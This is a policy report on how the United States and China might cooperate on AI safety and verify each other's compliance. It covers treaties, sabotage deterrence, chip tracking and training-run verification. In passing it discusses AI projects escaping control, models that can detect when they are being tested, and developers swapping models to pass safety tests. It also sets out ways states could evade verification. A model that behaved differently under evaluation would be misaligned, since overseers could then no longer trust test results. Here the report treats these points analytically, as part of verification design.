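The United Nations is a less likely go-between. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that the two countries disagree about the UN's role and about the values AI rules should reflect.

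Another possible arrangement is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which several governments launched without China in November 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that China was left out. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is now an obvious candidate for membership. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the foreign institutes.

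The main objection to any go-between is that it creates another place from which secrets can leak. Either side may also suspect it of favouring the other. The two countries could limit the damage from leaks by sending only less sensitive material, such as tests for deception by AI models. A go-between is clearly useful in a crisis because neither government has to be seen inviting the other's experts.

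### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also setting up an international body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and its first members signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it, and its foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members, Yicai reports.

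*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, summarises the WAICO agreement. A Council makes decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and the Council may admit non-members as observers. WAICO's three priorities are helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years.

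Many observers see WAICO as a competitor to Western bodies. SESEC describes it as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) cites the Chinese magazine Caixin, which describes a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, capable open-weight models give China's diplomacy its appeal. It adds that when China refers to "human control" of AI, it effectively means control by Communist Party bodies.

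At the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke warmly of it, calling it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, includes two views of the organization (WAICO). Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, says that China's strategy of building parallel institutions competes directly with the European Union for influence, and points out that Serbia, a European country, was a founding member of WAICO. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China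 was already running with individual countries. She suggests that it could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

WAICO would make a poor go-between for Washington and Beijing, because China founded and hosts it and the United States is not a member. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep it separate from the bilateral talks. But many people in its member countries are likely to use Chinese open-weight models, so a good safety test that spread through WAICO could be used on systems that an agreement between the two governments would not cover.

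### A jointly run research centre

Scientists from both countries could also work in the same building or share a computing cluster. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind, a shared AI programme under international oversight. It argues that a country close to a decisive lead in AI would frighten its rivals, perhaps into a pre-emptive attack, and that joint development would remove the reason for fear. It sets out a series of increasingly ambitious milestones but does not explain who would run the programme or own the results.

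A modest joint centre is easier to imagine. The two governments could put it in a neutral country and limit its work to models whose weights are already public. Staff from both sides would have to approve each job before it ran on the cluster, and the centre would publish everything it found. The main risk is that researchers would still reveal some of what they knew in daily conversation, although such exchange is also the purpose of working together.

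A dishonest partner could send people to collect know-how, tamper with shared software or use the computers for something else. US law would also be an obstacle, because the centre's chips and any unpublished methods its American staff shared could need licences.

A joint programme to build frontier AI would also leave the technical problem of alignment unsolved. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, argue that nobody knows how to align very advanced AI, including any international body that might take charge of it. The forum post's case for a joint programme is that separate national programmes would bring similar economic gains with far greater risks of war and loss of control. That may be true, but a breakdown in relations would do more damage to a shared programme than to any looser arrangement, because each side would keep what it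 had learned and the host country would keep a computing cluster that both wanted.

### Chips or market access for safety commitments

The United States could offer China something China wants in return for safer AI practices. For instance, China might promise that its developers would test every frontier model for hacking ability before releasing its weights, and let outsiders check that they had. The United States would then license the export of some advanced chips to China.

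Licensing chip exports in instalments would limit the gains from cheating. If Washington licensed 100,000 chips at once and China then stopped testing, China would keep all 100,000. If Washington licensed 10,000 at a time and checked compliance before each new batch, China could gain at most 10,000 chips by cheating. Beijing would worry that Washington could accept the testing and then delay the licences. US export policy can change quickly. In 2025, the US reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within about three months.

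Most of the specialists who favour talks oppose this kind of deal. Sheehan argues that AI safety requires sustained effort, and that a government making a half-hearted concession will not sustain it. He would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips. MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading chips for limits on open-source models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, also wants to keep them out of the safety talks.

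A defender of trading chip sales for safety work could reply that a country with something to lose has a better reason to keep its word. In Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader shares knowledge in exchange for restraint, the laggard complies because the leader can stop sharing. But judging how carefully a country does safety work is much harder than counting chips. A Chinese laboratory could run every required test carelessly and still pass the inspection. A broken trade truce could also end the safety work along with the chip sales.

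Access to American models would be even harder to offer. Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing, in which selected partners use its Mythos model to find weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's chief executive also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

### A treaty to halt frontier development

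Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's draft of a much more drastic arrangement. They believe that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. The draft would work as follows:

1. The United States and China form an Executive Council, in which each has a veto, and bring in as many other countries as possible.
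2. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and moves it to a declared site that inspectors can visit.
3. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer submits all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. Smaller runs are free.
4. Each country bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make violations harder to detect.
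5. The limits stay until the danger has passed, perhaps for decades. One possible condition for lifting them is that alignment researchers have solved such problems successfully for years.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times the permitted maximum. A foreign data centre may now rent Chinese companies about 47 times the computing power of 16 H100s without a US licence. Someone who hid 16 H100s would have to run them at full speed for about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

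But Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, the same cheat could train an equally capable model in about three days. They would therefore restrict research, a step they call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

The treaty's ban would make alignment techniques harder to share. It covers publishing and teaching prohibited research, and larger training runs could use only methods on an approved list. An improved version of training on human preferences might need permission, because it would also make models more useful. The treaty would give alignment researchers more time but restrict some of their work, though its technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations.

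Both countries would have to reveal where their chips are, show inspectors their training code and let the other side interview their researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that this risks leaks and that the United States would give up its lead. Cheating would also bring a greater advantage than under any other agreement discussed here, because a country that secretly continued development would be the only one advancing the frontier.

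The draft therefore relies on inspections, spies and protection for whistleblowers. But inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the whole Executive Council agreed, and at first the Council would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would have to decide how to respond without seeing the site.

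Under the draft treaty, enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a project, and the other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. If the treaty collapsed, each side would know where the other's chips were, and both could resume training quickly because the draft leaves the chips in working order.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk, had since called for slower frontier development, the German Marshall Fund reports. Trump rejected the idea, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The executives' request was also much more limited than the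 treaty, which would require a halt that might last decades.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States could also restrain each other without signing anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain complete dominance, and that the fear of sabotage should stop either side from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation.

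Each state would use its intelligence services to watch its rival's AI projects and make clear which activities it would not tolerate. If the rival went ahead with one, the other state might secretly spoil a training run, then attack the data centre's computers and, in the extreme case, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on what would trigger each step, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. A partial precedent is that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

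Mutual sabotage doesn't require either side to trust the other or hand over secrets, although both must expect to be spied on. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see its main weakness as the incentive for a state to hide a project or protect it so well that nobody could stop it. Security at AI laboratories would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in a foreign government. They rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a coordinated halt, the policy they favour. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if secret sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

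Supporters can answer that frontier training still needs thousands of chips in large, visible buildings. Barnett and Scher agree that sabotage is probably feasible for now. Deterrence does not depend on good relations, though a serious crisis would make a false alarm and a violent response more likely.

Under this strategy, sharing alignment techniques could make an attack either less or more likely. A rival might attack because it fears that a project will escape control, so evidence of good alignment could reassure it. But the rival might instead fear that the project will succeed and obey its owners, and the same evidence would make that fear worse.

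### The eight arrangements compared

The ratings below are judgements based on how each arrangement would run.

| Arrangement | Trust needed | Secrets exposed | Dependence on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided publication | None | Only what the authors publish | None |
| Parallel action | Little | Few: general practices and approaches to testing | Low: each side acts for its own reasons |
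| Protocols and incident reports | Some, to believe a report | Few in protocols, more in reports | Low for protocols, moderate for reports |
| Exchange through a third party | Little in the rival, a good deal in the go-between | Some, mainly to the go-between | Moderate |
| Joint centre or cluster | Considerable | Some if it studies public models, many if it builds frontier AI | Moderate to high |
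| Chips or market access for safety | Some, less if the deal runs in instalments | Some: test results and compliance records | High |
| Treaty limiting frontier development | Little in principle, if the checks work | Many: chip locations, training code and data | Very high |
| Threatened sabotage | None, though each side must believe the other's threats | None willingly, but many through spying | High, through each side's own intelligence |

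## How could each side check the other without seeing its secrets?

An agreement to limit AI development, or to trade chips for safety work, depends on verification, but an inspector with enough access to detect cheating may also be able to steal a model.

### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals fail to reach arms deals because inspectors would learn more than whether each side is complying. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should prefer a deal that leaves them equally strong for less money. Their failure to make one is usually explained by fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. States refuse to do so because of what else the inspectors would see.

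In their model, a deal works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth the risk, and learn so little else that their own government would rather keep the deal than exploit what they found. In a simplified version, suppose a state would gain 30 units by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. It would lose on average by cheating once the chance of detection passed 60%, which is 30 / (30 + 20). If the state can safely open up only enough to give inspectors a 40% chance of catching it, there is no deal. An instrument that revealed less about everything else might raise the safe level to 70%, and the two sides could then agree on any chance of detection between 60% and 70%.

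Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly had people in the inspection teams. US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

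Arms control negotiators have found ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because civilian factories could easily switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The treaty that followed relied partly on a sensor at one missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

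Satellites can see a large data centre, but it is harder to tell what its chips are doing, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a hacking model. Inspectors who entered the building to check could also be exposed to the model weights and training code, a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Rivals should therefore find it much easier to agree on counting chips than on checking how they are used.

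Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Better verification tools can't create that openness, but they would remove one good reason to refuse a deal.

### Counting chips and finding them

The simplest check needs no new technology. Each country declares its AI chips, and inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests concentrating on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres are hard to find and few companies can make the chips. For example, only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need. Chips that China makes itself are a gap in this plan.

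A chip could also report its location by exchanging signed messages with servers at known places. The delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from the server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could cheat by answering from a different machine.

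Chips already sold are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Inspectors would also need to look beyond the famous laboratories, which together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, Epoch AI estimates. The job is growing too, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

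### Records from inside the chip

Many chips have secure boot, a feature that lets them run only approved system software. That software could record which code and data produced a model and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner cannot read. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think this would give the clearest view of what a chip has done.

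They also doubt that today's chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust records from chips that its rival's companies designed.

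### Watching power and network traffic

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between machines, and inspectors compare it with what the declared job should produce. Power meters show whether the chips are doing more work than the declared job requires.

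These measurements are imprecise, and the same percentage error can hide more computing at a larger site. If the meters at a site with 100,000 H100s were accurate to within 5%, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that restricts what chips can do without monitoring their work. Inspectors would leave fast connections within each group of, say, 128 chips but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text uses little bandwidth. It could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

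### Re-running part of a training run

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) shaped much of the later work. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Shavit proposed a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps the code, the data and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
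3. Inspectors choose some stretches of the training run at random. They start from one saved version, repeat the training and see whether they arrive at the next.

Checkers would need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a developer had faked 5% of the record, 60 random checks would expose it about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing every fake is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If the run were divided into 10,000 segments and each check repeated one, those checks would take 0.6% of the original computing. A developer might still forge a record that passes, and the extra tests meant to prevent this are unfinished.

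Baker and colleagues extend the idea from training models to running them, and combine it with power sensors. Re-running confirms that the declared work took place, while the sensors help to rule out undeclared work. To protect the developer's secrets, the inspectors would use a "trusted cluster". The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, and the inspected side controls everything that leaves the room, so the cluster can take in a great deal of information but release little more than a "pass" or "fail".

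### Proving which model took a test

A developer could pass a safety test by submitting a well-behaved model and then selling a different one. A cryptographic fingerprint guards against this. It is a short string of characters computed from the weights, and changing even one weight changes the string. The check would go as follows:

1. The developer and the inspectors agree on a program that will run the test.
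2. Each encrypts its own contribution, the model on one side and the questions on the other, so that only that program can read them.
3. The chip runs the program and signs a statement with the score and the model's fingerprint.
4. Inspectors compare that fingerprint with the one on the servers that the public uses.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic, according to Baker and colleagues. The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip, so the flaws described above also apply. The secret questions might also draw out more than a score from the developer's model, though limiting the result to "pass" or "fail" mostly prevents that.

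### People who might talk

An AI developer would find it harder to hide a violation that many of its staff knew about. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. An agreement could give staff regular private meetings with inspectors and reward those who reported a violation. In Iraq, the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed much of the hidden biological weapons programme.

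A state can try to evade checks by using a small, loyal team, and such teams will become more capable as AI does more of the research. In China, an engineer who spoke to an American inspector might also fear the counter-espionage law, unless the agreement clearly protected such conversations. States can spy on each other without permission, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

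### How large would a secret site be?

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A run at that limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s working at 40% of their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The estimates of power and visibility below come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^26 | Power | How easily could outsiders find it? |
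|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 megawatts | Hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 10 megawatts | Satellites usually find it, unless someone has disguised it |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 megawatt | Its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's |
| 100 | 80 years | 0.1 megawatts | It fits inside a 12-metre container |

A cheat who wanted to finish within a year would need about 8,000 H100s. They would fill roughly 1,600 square metres and draw 8 megawatts, or 11 using the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling. That is close to the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. The limit comes from one study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the cheat could spread the work over several smaller sites, which is less efficient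 but increasingly practical.

A lower limit on training runs is easier to break secretly, because exceeding it takes less computing. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that 100 chips in a container could exceed in ten months.

### When less computing is enough

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. In a year, 2,000 hidden H100s could train a model that needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

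backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The figure is also for single training runs, without the experiments that taught Anthropic how to do so much with so little. A cheat who had not learned or stolen those methods would need more chips.

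Still, 10^26 is clearly too high for a limit meant to stop frontier development. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that set a maximum. Two ban only training runs above 10^27, which would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though both would require a licence from 10^25. Even a well-chosen number would go out of date. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a given AI capability forever, and see verification as a way to gain time to build defences.

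The total computing power used in training also doesn't fully determine what a model can do, because a model trained within the limit can do more when its owner spends more on running it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI describes a simulated cyberattack that no model completed until testers let it process at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

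OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who prefers it to computing power alone because it captures gains in efficiency. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that it is easy to game and leaves out the abilities that models gain from later training. Pachocki meant it for laboratories that set their own limits. Rival states would find it harder to check than computing power, because inspectors would have to test the model itself. A developer could give them a deliberately weakened copy, and the measure would not help them find a hidden model.

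### What is ready?

The main assessments agree that people could start work soon and that most of the technology could not. This table draws on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart:

| Method | Readiness | How a determined state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count declared chips | Usable now, if the host lets them in | Keep other chips somewhere else |
| Location reports and records from chips | Need much better security, and perhaps new chips | Steal the key or exploit a flaw in the design |
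| Network taps | Need years of work, and the strongest need redesigned hardware | Disguise the traffic or send it by an untapped route |
| Power sensors with re-running | Need trusted clusters and solutions to several technical problems | Hide small jobs within the margin of error, or forge the training record |
| Sealed tests of a model | Early trials only | Break the chip's security |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Rely on a few loyal people |
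| Intelligence | In use already | Use small sites and good counter-intelligence |

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic because they found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, and a cheater might have to defeat several independent checks at once. But most of those answers have not been put into practice or tested against a hostile government. Writing a year later, Koopmanschap and Barten think known chips are manageable because inspectors could, in the worst case, insist on switching them off. They consider hidden chips the weakest point. They leave out legal and political obstacles, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

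Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology, but Coe and Vaynman expect a nervous state to refuse more access. The checks that are ready now tend to either reveal a lot or prove little. One exception may be a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

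### Has the rival really adopted the method?

An inspector who has counted every chip still does not know how a laboratory aligns its models. Suppose a Chinese developer promises to use an American technique that trains models to admit their mistakes. The inspector would have to establish four things:

1. The developer carried out the training. Re-running a sample could confirm this, if the developer brought its data and code to a trusted cluster.
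2. The model that the public uses is the one that received the training. Fingerprints could confirm this, but only for servers that the inspector knows about.
3. Nobody has retrained the model since.
4. The technique worked.

The first and third are difficult because post-training uses too little computing for a power meter to detect, about 0.2% of the total for DeepSeek's V3. A developer could skip the agreed step, or undo it afterwards, and the difference in power use would fall within the meter's margin of error. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and warn that the methods may not catch smaller-scale violations.

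The fourth problem has no good solution even for a laboratory checking its own model, because some models can detect when they are being tested. Even a perfect chain of signatures would prove only that a particular model passed a particular test.

Aiming to verify that one named model went through the training is easier than verifying that all of a developer's models did. For one model, the developer can present the evidence, and nobody has to search for secret data centres. For all of them, the inspector has to rule out models that the developer never mentioned. Published weights also help because they let testers see how a model behaves, though usually not which method made it behave that way.

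For most purposes, checking how a model behaves would be better than checking how it was trained. Two governments could agree that a model must pass certain tests before release and let each developer choose how to pass them. Developers would also not have to reveal their training methods, which they may guard more closely than the number of chips they have.

Full verification of safety practices requires much deeper access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It is hard to imagine Anthropic giving the same access to Chinese officials, or DeepSeek giving it to Americans.

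Sharing a technique does not always require proof that the other side is using it. A laboratory that adopts a free technique because it improves the product has no reason to pretend. Cheating becomes tempting when a technique is expensive or makes a model less useful, or when a government has been promised something in return for its use.

### Building the instruments together

Specialists often propose joint research on verification as a first project for rivals, and Bucknall and colleagues rate it among the safest. Neither side is likely to trust a monitoring device that the other designed alone, so both have a practical reason to take part. The research can use old chips and public models, so neither side has to expose its best systems. It has to begin years before any treaty that would depend on it. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a precedent.

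One partner could build a backdoor, or hidden function, into a shared device. The backdoor could send a laboratory's secrets abroad, falsely report that a data centre was obeying the rules, or shut down thousands of chips in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple design and publish it. Each country would scan the devices before installing them and take a random sample apart. The devices would have no internet connection, so that nobody could easily collect their data or send them all a command.

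Scanning is realistic for a power sensor, which can be very simple. It is much harder for a processor advanced enough to analyse a training run, because a small change to its circuits could be almost impossible to find. Devices that can switch off a chip when its owner breaks the rules carry a further risk because they are kill switches, which Pakistani officials feared in American nuclear locks. Requiring several countries to approve each shutdown would reduce that risk. A first project could avoid it by building sensors that only measure.
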